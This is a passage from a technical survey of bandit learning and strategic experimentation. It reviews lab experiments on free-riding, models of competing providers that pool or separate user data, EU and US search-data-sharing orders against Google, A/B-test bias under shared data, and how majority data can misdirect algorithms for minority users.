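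*Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) tested the model of Keller and colleagues with 100 participants in groups of two or three. Each group played six games, which lasted two minutes on average and ended at a random time. The safe arm paid 10 points per second. A risky arm had a one-half chance of being good. A good one paid 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds, and a bad one paid nothing. In the *strategic* treatment, the risky arms in a group were either all good or all bad, so members could learn from each other's results. In the *control* treatment, each member's risky arm was good or bad independently of the others, so those results carried no information about it.

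This design gives a sharp test because a success proves that the explored option is good. In the best history-dependent equilibrium, all players follow the lone user's rule and explore until the belief falls to 0.23, so they should behave the same way in both treatments at any given belief. In a Markov equilibrium, however, at least one player free-rides at beliefs somewhat above 0.23.

| Measure | Pairs: strategic | Pairs: control | Threes: strategic | Threes: control |
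|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration at beliefs where Markov equilibria predict free-riding | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Players who followed a simple cutoff | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
| Time with exactly one explorer, before any success | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Switches between arms per player | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

Players explored less when they could learn from others (the strategic treatment), and they often seemed to take turns. Hoelzemann and Klein reject the best history-dependent equilibrium as a description of play and find that behaviour is closer to the Markov equilibria, especially in pairs. Eye-tracking supports the view that players used each other's results. Players in pairs directed 61% of their fixations at their own payoffs in the strategic treatment, compared with 87% in the control treatment. Players also earned more when they could learn from others, by about 20%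 in pairs and 45% in groups of three.

Two details weaken the evidence for purely strategic free-riding. First, players in the strategic treatment explored less even at high beliefs, where exploring was in their own interest whatever the others did. In pairs, they explored 68% of the time, compared with 90% in the control treatment. Second, players had little to gain from coordinating better. Expected earnings for a pair member were 1,699 points in the best equilibrium and about 1,690 in the Markov equilibria, a difference of roughly ten Australian cents.

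Hoelzemann and Klein found no encouragement effect, but theory predicts none when, as in their experiment, a success proves that the risky option is good. For the same reason, the experiment could not show whether people would reach the joint optimum in a setting with Brownian noise, where history-dependent behaviour makes it possible.

Brütt (2025), in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, obtained a much more favourable result. In an online experiment, 384 students from the University of Amsterdam's subject pool played 30 rounds in pairs, with a new partner each round. Each round had two stages, and in each stage players chose how much effort to invest in a project that was good with probability one half. If a project was good, more effort made a breakthrough more likely, and a breakthrough paid both players €13. Some pairs shared a project, while in others each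 player had a separate one. Brütt also varied whether players could see their partner's effort after the first stage.

For joint projects, theory predicts that players will invest less if their partner can see how much they invest. A partner who sees an effort fail becomes more pessimistic and less willing to invest in the second stage. The table shows average effort in the first stage as a share of the maximum.

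| Project and effort | Predicted in equilibrium | Observed | Best for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, visible | 10% | 71% | 100% |
| Joint, hidden | 34% | 61% | 100% |
| Separate, visible | 50% | 57% | 74% |
| Separate, hidden | 47% | 50% | 74% |

Players with joint projects invested far more than predicted, and they invested more when their partner could see it. The effect of visibility is only marginally significant in joint projects alone (p = 0.058), but it is clearer when Brütt combines joint and separate projects (p = 0.029). Players understood that failure was worse news after a larger effort. They became more pessimistic when their partner had invested more, and they expected their partner to react the same way, but this did not make them invest less.

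Brütt favours the explanation that players led by example and established a norm of high effort. Players who had seen high effort in earlier rounds tended to invest more in later ones, even though they now had a different partner. This behaviour depends on history, but it differs from the punishment scheme of Hörner and colleagues. Brütt found no sign that players rewarded or punished their partner's first-stage effort in the second stage. Kwon (2020), cited by Brütt, also found in an experiment that groups kept exploring at more pessimistic beliefs than theory predicts.

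Short-sightedness could explain part of the high effort. A player who ignored the second stage and cared only about their own money would invest 81% in the first stage of a joint project, which is more than players actually did. But short-sightedness would not explain why visibility raised effort. Unlike in the other two experiments, a breakthrough also paid both partners directly. This gives each player another reason to free-ride, but it also means that effort visibly helps the partner. The high effort in Brütt's teams is therefore not evidence that people would explore as much when they can give each other only information.

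## Rival providers: how much of the joint benefit reaches users

Most people who use a learning system choose only their provider, and the provider's algorithm decides which arms to show them. If users can leave for a rival, each provider has a reason to pick an algorithm that serves them well. Jagadeesan and colleagues study how much of the joint benefit users receive under this competition.

### The model

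Two providers first commit to algorithms. The N users, who all have the same preferences, then choose a provider at the same time and stay with it until the end. The providers either keep separate data or pool it. Pooling does not always require an agreement, since one search engine can send queries to another and learn from the results.

The same pair of algorithms can lead to several user equilibria, so a provider trying to maximize its users cannot be sure how many an algorithm will attract. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that each provider judges an algorithm by the user equilibrium that gives the provider the fewest users. If providers judged by the one that gives them the most, any pair of identical algorithms would be an equilibrium between the providers, because each would already expect to get all N users.

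### Competition for a single user

With only one user, at least one provider offers the single-user optimum in every equilibrium, and the user chooses it. This is Theorem 1 of the paper, and it holds for both separate and pooled data. Suppose neither provider offers the optimum. The provider offering the lower reward does not get the user, and if the two are tied, neither is sure to get the user. The losing provider, or either one in a tie, could win the user for certain by switching to the best single-user algorithm, so the pair is not an equilibrium.

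Two providers are enough for this result, just as two firms selling the same product are enough to drive its price down to cost. Only one provider needs a good algorithm. The other can offer anything, since no algorithm it could switch to would guarantee that it wins the user.

### Separate data: why users gather on one provider

With more users, a provider's quality depends on its size as well as its algorithm. Suppose an incumbent and an entrant compete for eleven users. The incumbent gives a lone user a total reward of 50, and each additional user raises everyone's reward by 1.5. The entrant's better algorithm gives a lone user 60, and each additional user raises everyone's reward by 3.

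| Users with the provider | Incumbent: reward per user | Entrant: reward per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 51.5 | 63 |
| 3 | 53 | 66 |
| 9 | 62 | 84 |
| 10 | 63.5 | 87 |
| 11 | 65 | 90 |

If all eleven users are with the incumbent, each gets 65. A user who moved to the entrant alone would get 60, so nobody moves, even though each would get 90 if they all moved together. Having all eleven with the entrant is also an equilibrium.

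No split between the two providers can last. For example, suppose the incumbent has nine users, who get a reward of 62 each, and the entrant has two, who get 63 each. A user who leaves the incumbent becomes the entrant's third user and gets 66, while a user who leaves the entrant becomes the incumbent's tenth and gets 63.5. Either user gains by moving because the move makes the group they join larger.

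The general proof (Lemma 12) requires information monotonicity, the property that an algorithm serves a user no worse when it has more data from others. Specifically, each algorithm's reward must either rise strictly with the number of users or not depend on it at all, and at least one provider's reward must rise. Call that provider's algorithm A and the other's B, and suppose they have n and m users, both more than zero. If no user of A wants to move, then R_B(m + 1) ≤ R_A(n). If no user of B wants to move, then R_A(n + 1) ≤ R_B(m). Since R_A rises with the number of users,

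R_B(m + 1) ≤ R_A(n) < R_A(n + 1) ≤ R_B(m).

B would therefore have to serve its users worse with m + 1 users than with m, which contradicts information monotonicity. In every equilibrium, all users use the same provider.

### Any level between the two optima

If the incumbent gives each of its N users at least as much as the entrant would give its first user, then everyone staying with the incumbent is an equilibrium. The entrant can give its first user at most the single-user optimum, so an incumbent that gives every user at least that much can keep them all, no matter how much better the entrant would be with the same number of users.

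Theorem 2 follows from this observation. Suppose the single-user optimum in the example is 60 and the global optimum is 90, and take any number in between, such as 72. The theorem assumes that some algorithm gives exactly 72 to eleven users, which is a mild assumption because a provider can usually lower its quality gradually by making more of its choices at random. Let both providers use this algorithm. If one provider switches to a different algorithm, it is still an equilibrium for all users to stay with its rival, because the first user to leave would get at most 60. The provider that switched could therefore still end up with no users, so by its own standard it has gained nothing. The two identical algorithms are thus an equilibrium, and the user quality level is 72.

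The same argument works for every level from the single-user optimum to the global optimum. Theorem 3 rules out anything lower, as the next section explains.

In the earlier example with noisy rewards, these limits are 0.563 and 0.654 for ten users. If each provider's algorithm explores until the belief falls to some fixed cutoff below 1/2, the value formula of Hörner and colleagues implies that it serves its users better the more of them it has, so every level between the limits can be an equilibrium. At the lowest level, both providers stop exploring at a belief of 0.424, whereas the joint optimum continues to 0.127. Users then abandon a good arm 74% of the time instead of 15%. They stay because their combined data makes up for the poor algorithm, and the first user to leave could get at most 0.563 from a rival. With 100 users, the best equilibrium rises to 0.727, but the worst is still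 0.563.

The users fail to reach the outcome they all want because each can move only alone, not because any of them is free-riding. In the example with eleven users, if three moved together, they would get 66 each instead of 65. The eight left behind would then get 60.5 each, so they would want to follow.

The result also depends on how pessimistic the providers are. If a provider could rely on users to settle on whichever equilibrium is best for the users, all users would go to the provider with the higher R_A(N). The proof of Theorem 1 would then apply with R_A(N) in place of R_A(1), and only the global optimum would remain.

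### Market entry and the choice of equilibrium

Theorem 2 does not determine which equilibrium occurs. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue informally that the order of arrival can lead to the worst one. If one provider enters first, all users join it. A later provider can win them only if its reward for a single user exceeds what each user gets when the first provider serves all N. The incumbent in the example could therefore lower its quality from 65 to 60 without losing any users. If it has time to collect data before the rival arrives, it can give users 60 with an even worse algorithm.

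A provider may offer users more than it needs to if it values its reputation, or less if it earns money by recommending certain content, such as advertisements.

The model does not allow users to change provider partway through. Jagadeesan and colleagues leave open the case where users can switch and providers keep separate data, because it is unclear what a user who has tried both providers would know. Ruling out switching probably makes entry look harder than it is for a product such as a coding assistant, because programmers who try a new assistant on a few tasks give it data without giving up the old one.

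### Pooled data: competing to explore less

If the providers pool their data, a large provider no longer has an advantage over a small one. A user who leaves for a smaller rival still benefits from everyone's data. But that user can now also benefit from exploration by the other provider's users, which creates a different problem.

Suppose the two providers of the coding assistant pool their data and both use the test-first algorithm, which saves each of the ten users 5.39 minutes. If one provider switches to the greedy algorithm, the first user to move to it free-rides, as in the earlier example, and saves 5.87 minutes. The other users have the same incentive to move, however many have already done so, because a test takes half a minute of a user's time and saves that user at most 0.2 minutes. All ten end up with the greedy provider, so nobody tests a large edit, and each saves 5.00 minutes.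 Two test-first providers are an equilibrium when data is separate but not when it is pooled. With pooled data and providers limited to these two algorithms, each user saves 5.00 minutes in every equilibrium.

Lemma 6 generalizes this reasoning. Two providers offering the same algorithm A are in equilibrium exactly when every user choosing A is an equilibrium of the previous section's exploration game, in which users choose their own algorithms and share all their data.

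The proof starts with both providers offering A and pooling their data, so every user gets R_A(N) from either one. Any division of users is then an equilibrium, including one that leaves the first provider with nobody. Suppose all N users are with the rival and the first provider switches to another algorithm, B. A user who moves to it will use B while everyone else uses A, and they will all still share data. That user faces the same choice as a player in the exploration game who considers changing from A to B. If no such change is worthwhile, the provider can still end up with no users, so it gains nothing by switching. If some change is worthwhile, the provider can offer that algorithm and be sure of attracting at least one user.

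Competition therefore pushes providers towards the algorithm that is best for each user given what the others do. As the previous section showed, this differs from the algorithm that is best for everyone. A provider that explored as much as the joint optimum requires would lose users to one that explored less.

### How far pooled data falls short

Jagadeesan and colleagues combine Lemma 6 with Bolton and Harris's results on the exploration game. They construct problems with one safe and one risky arm in which all equilibria between providers with identical algorithms give the same user quality level, which is below the global optimum. If users do not discount the future and also receive some outside information, this level is strictly between the single-user optimum and the global optimum (Theorem 4). If users discount the future and have no outside information, it may be as low as the single-user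 optimum (Theorem 5).

The example with noisy rewards illustrates both cases. With discounting, Lemma 6 implies that users get 0.599 each, the value of the symmetric Markov equilibrium calculated earlier. Without discounting, the natural measure is a user's total regret, for which Jagadeesan and colleagues restate a formula by Bolton and Harris:

total regret = ∫ w(q) × ℓ(q) / (ζ + K(q)) dq.

Here q runs over all beliefs from 0 to 1, ℓ(q) is the user's loss per unit of time at belief q, and K(q) is the total number of users on the risky arm. The constant ζ is the rate at which outside information arrives, compared with the information from one user's trial. The weight w(q) reflects how much time the belief tends to spend near q. In this example, w(q) is 1/[q(1 − q)²] for q below the initial belief of 1/2 and 1/[q²(1 − q)] above it. (The printed formula lacks a factor of 2 for beliefs below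 the initial one, which the figures here include.)

A user who explores at a low belief raises their own ℓ(q), but also raises K(q), which reduces the loss for everyone. The table shows results for ten users, and its second column uses ζ = 0.1.

| Arrangement | With discounting: value per user | Without discounting: total regret per user |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data, worst equilibrium | 0.563 | 2.00 |
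| Pooled data | 0.599 | 1.25 |
| Separate data, best equilibrium | 0.654 | 0.33 |

Pooling gives users about 40% of the possible gain with discounting and 45% without it, which falls between the worst and best outcomes with separate data. A regulator should therefore favour pooling if it expects an entrenched incumbent to do the minimum, but not if it expects users to find the best provider.

Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that pooling data is a poorer remedy than keeping it separate and steering the market towards its best equilibrium. This is correct within the model, but they do not describe how to steer the market. A regulator would need to know which provider would be best if it had all the users, and get enough users to move at the same time, whereas ordering a firm to share data requires neither.

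The shortfall under pooling may also depend on which algorithms Jagadeesan and colleagues' model allows. Each algorithm must choose an arm using only the provider's current beliefs about the arms, as Thompson sampling and several other standard algorithms do. This rules out the punishment scheme of Hörner and colleagues, in which users stop exploring when they see someone else stop. A provider cannot respond in this way to a rival that explores too little, because two histories that lead to the same belief must lead to the same choice.

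Providers might sustain much more exploration if they could commit to rules such as "explore only while the rival's users do". Users in Hörner and colleagues' model must make the threat to stop exploring credible, but providers would not need to, because they commit to their algorithms in advance. This is an inference from the two models, and neither paper proves it. Such rules would also require the pooled data to show which arms the rival had used.

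### Users who care only about the present

Aridor and colleagues find that when two providers compete for fully myopic users, both choose the greedy algorithm in equilibrium, which leads to high regret. In the coding example, a myopic user always prefers a greedy provider to one that tests large edits, so neither provider finds out whether large edits are better.

Jagadeesan and colleagues interpret this finding as good alignment, since each user gets what is best for them at the moment of choosing. Their own model gives the same result for myopic users, and the interpretation is convincing in that case because myopic users who all start at the same time gain nothing from one another's data.

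The interpretation is less convincing if users arrive one after another. Later users would gain from tests on earlier ones, even if each cares only about their own visit. A planner who counted all users equally would want some exploration, but competition would prevent it. Whether the greedy outcome counts as aligned therefore depends on whether alignment is judged by the benefit to the current user or to the whole sequence of users.

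### Orders to share search data

Web search is the main market in which regulators have ordered a provider to share user data. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* justify this with reasoning that resembles the market-entry argument. Google has had more than 90% of the European market for decades, and its users' data improves its results, which reinforces its position. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a law on very large platforms, therefore requires Google to give rival search engines anonymised data on users' queries, the results they see and what they click.

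Google's first attempt to comply had little effect. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) describes the dataset Google has offered since March 2024. The dataset included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. Google released the data quarterly, and it was on average four and a half months old when a rival received it. According to the European Commission, the dataset left out between 90% and 100% of unique queries and had no meaningful uptake. A small search engine probably needs the rare queries most, because its own users supply enough examples of the common ones.

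On 16 July 2026, the Commission set binding terms for a better dataset. Google must anonymise and share the data it uses to improve its own search, and providers of AI chatbots that search the web can also apply for it. Google must wait at least seven days before sharing a query, but otherwise keep the delay as close as technically feasible to its internal one. To protect privacy, it must leave out queries that contain rare terms and place each user in a group of at least 1,000 with the same location, device type and language. Each recipient can get access for up to five years, at a price that covers the cost of sharing plus a reasonable return.

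Sharing must begin in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). In late September, Google took the Commission to court and asked for the order to be suspended, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

In this arrangement, information flows only from Google to its rivals, whereas in the model the data is pooled. The one-way flow is still enough to weaken the barrier to entry. If the entrant in the eleven-user example had the incumbent's data, it might offer its first user 80 instead of 60, and an incumbent that gave its users 65 would lose them.

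But the order may also weaken Google's reason to explore. In the model, providers free-ride because they share the results of exploration, even though they share no algorithms. The Commission argues that Google "will therefore retain all incentives to innovate" because it does not have to share its algorithms, but that does not rule out this kind of free-riding. If Google tries an unfamiliar website high in its results and the site is poor, its own users get a worse result, and rivals can learn from their clicks a week later. The price that rivals pay covers the cost of preparing and delivering the data, but not the loss to those users. The seven-day delay and the ban on systematically copying Google's results limit the effect, but by how much is not yet known because sharing under the new terms has not begun.

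The benefit to rivals is also uncertain. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) argue that sharing should help address barriers caused by scale and network effects. The Commission lists ways rivals could use the data, such as improving spelling suggestions, ranking results and deciding which websites to index, but does not estimate how much their results would improve. If rivals have already reached the scale at which search quality stops improving noticeably, lack of data is not holding them back.

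In September 2025, a US federal judge ordered Google to share some of its search index and user-interaction data with qualified competitors. Both sides have appealed. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026.

Part of the American dispute concerns which provider users start with. The judge let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, and enforcers want the appeals court to reverse this, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). State enforcers also want Google banned from paying to be the default search engine on phones, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. In terms of the model, a default places many users with the same provider at once, so it can determine which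 equilibrium the market reaches. A ban would therefore be an attempt at the kind of steering that Jagadeesan and colleagues prefer to data sharing, but it would not by itself move users to the best provider.

### When A/B tests pick the wrong algorithm

Shared data can cause the same problem inside a single company. Providers often choose between algorithms with an *A/B test*, which randomly assigns each user to one of two algorithms and compares the results. Both algorithms usually learn from the data of all users in the test. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows that such a test can favour the algorithm that would be worse if everybody used it.

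Suppose the provider of the coding assistant assigns five of its ten users to the greedy algorithm and five to the test-first algorithm. The greedy group saves 5.67 minutes each and the test-first group 5.17, so the greedy algorithm appears half a minute better. But the greedy group does this well only because the test-first group tests large edits for it. If the provider gives everyone the greedy algorithm, each user saves 5.00 minutes, compared with 5.39 if everyone has the test-first algorithm.

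Li and colleagues prove that whether the test identifies the better algorithm depends on why the other one is worse. When a greedy algorithm runs alone, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. When it shares data with an algorithm that explores sensibly, its regret stays below a constant, while the other algorithm's regret grows like log T. The test therefore shows a small advantage for the greedy algorithm, although its true disadvantage is proportional to T. If the worse algorithm instead explores too much, it still incurs regret from that exploration when data is shared, so the test correctly shows it to be worse.

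Data sharing has affected such a test in the field. Li and colleagues describe an experiment on a large recommendation system in which some countries received an algorithm that promoted recently published content. Users in the other countries also began to consume more recent content. Their algorithm had not changed, but it was learning from the shared data. The experiment does not establish that the company would have chosen the wrong algorithm as a result.

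A company that repeatedly adopts the winners of such tests could explore less and less, even without competitors. Keeping the two groups' data separate would avoid the error, but each algorithm would have less to learn from, and the company would have to maintain two sets of data and models. Switching all users back and forth between the algorithms creates other problems, because users' behaviour changes over time and one algorithm's effects can appear while the other is running.

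Li and colleagues propose a check that takes less extra work because it uses the gradual rollouts companies already carry out. If overall performance falls as more users receive the test's apparent winner, that algorithm is probably the wrong choice. In the coding example, raising the number of greedy users from five to nine lowers the average saving across all ten from 5.42 to 5.15 minutes. But the company has to continue the rollout far enough to see the decline. Moving the first three users from the test-first to the greedy algorithm raises the average from 5.39 to 5.44 minutes, because seven tests are enough for ten people. The average starts to fall only when the fourth user moves.

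## When a user is guaranteed at least what they would get alone

The *single-user guarantee* means that a user gets at least the single-user optimum, max over A of R_A(1), when others are present. Users who choose their own arms always have it, because they can ignore what the others find. Users who can only choose a provider depend on its algorithm and on how other people's data changes what that algorithm does for them. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove the guarantee for two competing providers, with both separate and pooled data. The proofs differ, but each needs an assumption about how algorithms respond to more data.

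### Separate data: the threat from a rival

Theorem 3 shows that the user quality level lies between the single-user optimum and the global optimum in every equilibrium between providers with separate data. The upper limit holds because no provider can have more than N users, and the lower limit comes from competition between providers.

Suppose that, in the earlier example with eleven users and a single-user optimum of 60, both providers run poor algorithms, so that eleven users would get 58 each from the first provider or 55 each from the second. All eleven using the first provider is then an equilibrium among the users, because anyone who left would be alone with the second provider and get at most 55. The second provider could therefore end up with no users. If it switches to the best single-user algorithm, it can offer its first user 60, which is more than 58, so it is certain to attract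 someone. Since it gains by switching, the original pair of algorithms was not an equilibrium.

Now suppose the first provider would give eleven users 65 each but a lone user only 50, and the second still gives eleven users 55 each. All eleven may stay with the second provider, because a user who switched alone would get only 50. But the first provider can draw them away by offering a lone user 60. In an equilibrium between the providers, all the users can therefore be with one provider only if it gives each of them at least 60.

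The argument relies on each provider judging an algorithm by the fewest users it might attract. If providers were optimistic, both could offer the same algorithm in equilibrium even if it gave users less than they would get alone. A provider without a rival faces no threat of losing users to a better algorithm.

The proof also needs information monotonicity, because users might otherwise not gather on one provider. Suppose three users choose between two providers, which can offer only one algorithm. It gives each user 60 if one person uses it, 50 if two do and 40 if three do. Two users then share a provider and get 50 each. Neither gains by moving, because the mover would share the other provider with the third user and still get 50. Both get less than the 60 they would have alone.

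### Pooled data: the option of the lone user's policy

Theorem 7 gives the same lower limit for pooled data, but only for equilibria in which both providers offer the same algorithm, A. By Lemma 6, no user then wants to replace A with another algorithm while everyone else keeps it. One possible replacement is A*, the algorithm that is best for a lone user. If other people's data cannot make A* worse, a user who switched to it would get at least R_A*(1), the single-user optimum. Since switching is not worthwhile, A must already give at least as much:

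R_A(N) ≥ (reward from A* when the others use A) ≥ R_A*(1).

The two inequalities form Lemma 16 in the paper. The first holds because A is an equilibrium. The second is an instance of *side-information monotonicity*, the property that an algorithm gives its user at least R_A(1) no matter which algorithm the others use to add to the shared data. Theorem 7 assumes this property for every algorithm the providers could offer, but the proof uses it only for A*.

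That weaker condition holds whenever A* is the best of all possible policies for a lone user. Let V(p) be the highest expected reward such a user can get starting from belief p. The expected reward from any fixed plan is linear in p, and V(p) is the maximum over all plans, so the graph of V curves upwards. Other users' data may move the belief up or down, but it leaves the average belief unchanged. Because V curves upwards, these movements cannot lower its average value, so the extra data cannot lower the user's expected reward under A*.

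Free-riding can therefore eliminate everything users gain from each other, but no more. It eliminates the whole gain in the coding example with pooled data, where users save only the 5.00 minutes they would save alone.

### Which algorithms benefit from more data

An algorithm is *strictly information monotonic* if R_A(n) rises with every additional user of the same algorithm. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that this property and side-information monotonicity both hold in two settings.

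Lemma 8 shows that when users do not discount the future and receive some outside information, almost any algorithm has both properties, as long as it settles on the right arm as the belief approaches 0 or 1. The proof follows from the regret formula in the previous section, which divides a user's loss at each belief by the total rate at which information arrives. The loss depends only on the user's own algorithm, and other users can only increase the rate.

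Lemma 9 covers Thompson sampling with two users, a finite number of rounds and any discount factor. The coding example illustrates the proof. At belief q, Thompson sampling suggests a large edit with probability q, so the expected saving in that round is (1 − q) × 1 + q × 2q = 1 − q + 2q² minutes. At the initial belief of 0.25, this is 0.875 minutes. Suppose another user first tries one large edit. With probability 0.95 it saves nothing and the belief falls to 0.21, where the expected saving is 0.878 minutes. With probability 0.05 it succeeds and the belief rises to 1, where the saving is 2 minutes. The average saving after the trial is 0.934 minutes, up from 0.875, so the extra trial helps. The proof extends this to all rounds by working backwards from the last one.

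Outside these settings, an algorithm can do worse with more data. Suppose that in the example with noisy rewards, the initial belief is 0.8 and an overcautious algorithm permanently stops using the risky arm when the belief falls to 0.6. At that point the risky arm still yields 0.6 on average, compared with 0.5 for the safe arm. By the value formula given earlier, a lone user of this algorithm gets 0.781, while ten users who share data get 0.758 each. Faster learning moves the belief to 0.6 sooner, so the algorithm makes the same mistake earlier. Lemma 8 does not apply here because users discount the future and no outside information arrives to correct the mistake.

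Two providers with pooled data could not both offer the cautious algorithm in equilibrium, because either could attract users by offering the best policy for a lone user instead. A lone user with that policy would get 0.806, and a user who followed it alongside nine cautious users would get at least as much. A provider without competition could keep the cautious algorithm, and its users would then be worse off for sharing data.

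### Users who split at random

Theorem 3 also assumes that users do not choose their provider at random. Suppose two users face two providers that have separate data and use the same algorithm, A. Algorithm A gives a lone user 30 and two users 60 each, while a different algorithm would give a lone user 60. If both users pick the same provider, each gets 60, which equals the single-user optimum. If each tosses a coin, they pick the same provider only half the time, so each expects (30 + 60)/2 = 45, which is below that optimum.

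Tossing a coin is an equilibrium between the users, because neither has a reason to prefer one provider when the other user is equally likely to be with either. The providers are also in equilibrium. If one switches to the better single-user algorithm, both users may still be with the other provider, where they get 60 and have nothing to gain by leaving. The guarantee therefore fails because the data is scattered between the two providers, even though A gives users more as their number grows.

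With N users, the number of users on a given user's provider is one plus however many of the other N − 1 choose it. Jagadeesan and colleagues write the expected reward as if this number came from N coin tosses, which overlooks that the user is certain to be there. With two users, their formula would include a one-in-four chance that a user's own provider has no users.

The loss is much smaller when an algorithm depends less on how many users it has. In the example with noisy rewards, the worst equilibrium for ten users gives each of them 0.563, the single-user optimum. If they split at random between two providers with the same algorithm, each gets 0.560.

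A random split is also fragile. In the example with two users, if one picks the first provider with probability 0.6, the other can expect 48 from the first and 42 from the second, so both have a reason to choose the first. A lasting split is most plausible when people must commit before they can see what others are choosing. With pooled data, a split would do no harm, since the data is shared whichever provider each user chooses.

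### When a majority's data misdirects a minority

The guarantee concerns a user's expected reward, averaged over the possible values of the arms. In a particular case, other people's data can still lead an algorithm to the wrong choice. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of this in which a single policy is best for everyone.

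A navigation service guides T drivers, one after another, to a destination across one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of them, can reach only the top bridge. The other 5% are the minority. Of these, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge, and the rest can use either. Only this last group, 0.25% of all drivers, has a choice, so the service's mistakes can hurt only them. One bridge gives an average reward of 1/2 and the other 1/2 − 1/√T, but the service does not know which is which.

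The service uses *LinUCB*, a standard algorithm that estimates rewards optimistically for options with little data. It adds a bonus to each option's average reward so far and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times people have used the option. The table shows the bonuses after a million drivers, using the smallest bonus that Raghavan and colleagues' theorem allows.

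| Drivers in the data | Bonus for top bridge | Bonus for bottom bridge | Where LinUCB sends drivers who have a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority only | 0.149 | 0.034 | Top |
| Minority and majority | 0.008 | 0.033 | Bottom |

With a million drivers, the bridges differ by only 0.001, so the bonuses determine which one LinUCB chooses. It sends drivers over the bridge with less data, which is the top bridge when the minority is alone. When the majority is present, the top bridge has plenty of data, so LinUCB sends drivers over the bottom one.

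If the top bridge is better, the minority's total regret stays below a constant when it is alone but grows at least in proportion to √T when the majority is present. If the bottom bridge is better, the two results are reversed, so the minority benefits from the majority's presence.

The harm is smaller than these rates make it look. With a million drivers, about 2,500 have a choice, and each loses at most 0.001, so the total loss is at most 2.5. With more drivers, the total grows like √T, but the loss per driver shrinks because the two bridges are then closer in quality.

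### Why no algorithm can get the best of both cases

Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always do as well as the better of LinUCB with the minority alone and LinUCB with everyone. This is because the data is never enough to tell clearly which bridge is better. Suppose each trip either succeeds or fails. After a million drivers, about 50,000 have used the bottom bridge, so the estimate of its success rate has a standard error of about 0.002, twice the difference between the bridges. A larger T does not help, because the difference shrinks as fast as the standard error does.

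Any algorithm must therefore behave similarly in both cases. If it sends most drivers who have a choice over the top bridge when that is right, it will often do the same when that is wrong. When the two cases are equally likely, every algorithm has expected regret of order √T. No algorithm can therefore match the better of the two LinUCB runs in both cases, because that would require bounded regret in both.

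LinUCB does well in each case only because its preference for the less familiar bridge happens to be right, and no algorithm can have that luck in both cases. A provider can still protect the minority by running a separate copy of LinUCB on the minority's data alone. The minority then gets exactly what it would get without the majority, but loses the benefit of the majority's data when the bottom bridge is better.

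The example does not contradict the single-user guarantee either. If either bridge is equally likely to be the better one, a million drivers lose about 1.25 in total on average, with or without the majority. A learner that made the best use of its data could not do worse on average with the majority's data than without it, for the reason given above for A*. But people in a given city have only one pair of bridges, so better results in cities where the bridges are the other way round do not compensate them.

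### Does the harm disappear in the long run?

In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, Baek and Farias (2021) call the two-bridge example "somewhat pathological" because the difference between the bridges depends on the number of drivers. They instead fix the difference, let T grow without limit, and divide regret by log T, the rate at which regret grows under a good algorithm.

By this measure, the minority's regret is zero when the majority is present, whichever bridge is better, because drivers without a choice supply endless data on both bridges without adding to anyone's regret. Without the majority, only minority drivers who have a choice can test the top bridge. If the bottom bridge is better, those tests give them regret proportional to log T. In the limit, the majority's presence can therefore lower the minority's regret but never raise it.

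The limit may be a long way off. Suppose the top bridge is better by 0.001, and the service uses KL-UCB, the optimistic algorithm that Baek and Farias analyse. Their formula for the algorithm's bonus implies that, with the majority present and ignoring random noise in the averages, KL-UCB sends drivers over the worse bridge until about 700 million people have travelled. By then, about 1.75 million drivers have lost 0.001 each, or 1,750 in total. This loss is never made up, and it vanishes from the measure only because log T keeps growing. That growth is slow, since the logarithm of a billion is about 21. Baek and Farias acknowledge that the harm in early rounds remains, but treat it as insignificant in their setting.

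They also have a more general result for groups that each have access to a fixed set of arms. If the policy minimises total regret, no group loses in the long run from the presence of others. A group on its own would have to try each of its inferior arms about 2 log T/Δ² times, where Δ is the difference between that arm and the group's best one. When several groups share an inferior arm, the policy leaves the trials to the group with the smallest Δ. That group would have needed just as many trials alone, so it loses nothing, and the other groups avoid theirs. The next section considers whether this is a fair way to divide the trials.

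The result may fail when an option's value depends on the user's features, as in most personalised systems. The service then also uses what it learns from one kind of user to choose for other kinds. A policy that minimises total regret may make one group explore because mistakes with that group add little regret, even if the group would have needed less exploration alone.

Baek and Farias examine one such problem, choosing a dose of the blood thinner warfarin. They use records of 5,700 patients and count a choice as successful if it assigns the patient to the correct one of three dose ranges. The table shows each group's long-run regret, divided by log T, when the system learns from that group alone and when it learns from everyone under a policy that minimises total regret. The records identify racial groups only by letter.

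| Group | Learning from the group alone | Learning from everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Race A | 25.6 | 1.9 |
| Race B | 74.8 | 5.6 |
| Race C | 78.6 | 71.1 |
| Under 70 | 164.7 | 151.6 |
| 70 and over | 78.0 | 23.2 |

Every group gains, although race C and the under-70s gain less than a tenth. These figures come from solving for the long-run optimum in a model fitted to the records, so they do not show what happens to the first patients. Baek and Farias leave the case of a finite number of rounds to future work. That case matters most for the guarantee because real users take part for a limited time.

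### Greedy algorithms and diverse users

Raghavan and colleagues also find that if the users are diverse enough, a provider can do without deliberate exploration, and the harm from the majority's data nearly disappears.

In the model, each option offered to each user has d numerical features, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. "Diverse" means that every feature includes independent random variation of size ρ. A greedy algorithm then receives a wide range of feature combinations simply because users and options vary. It updates its estimates after each batch of Y users.

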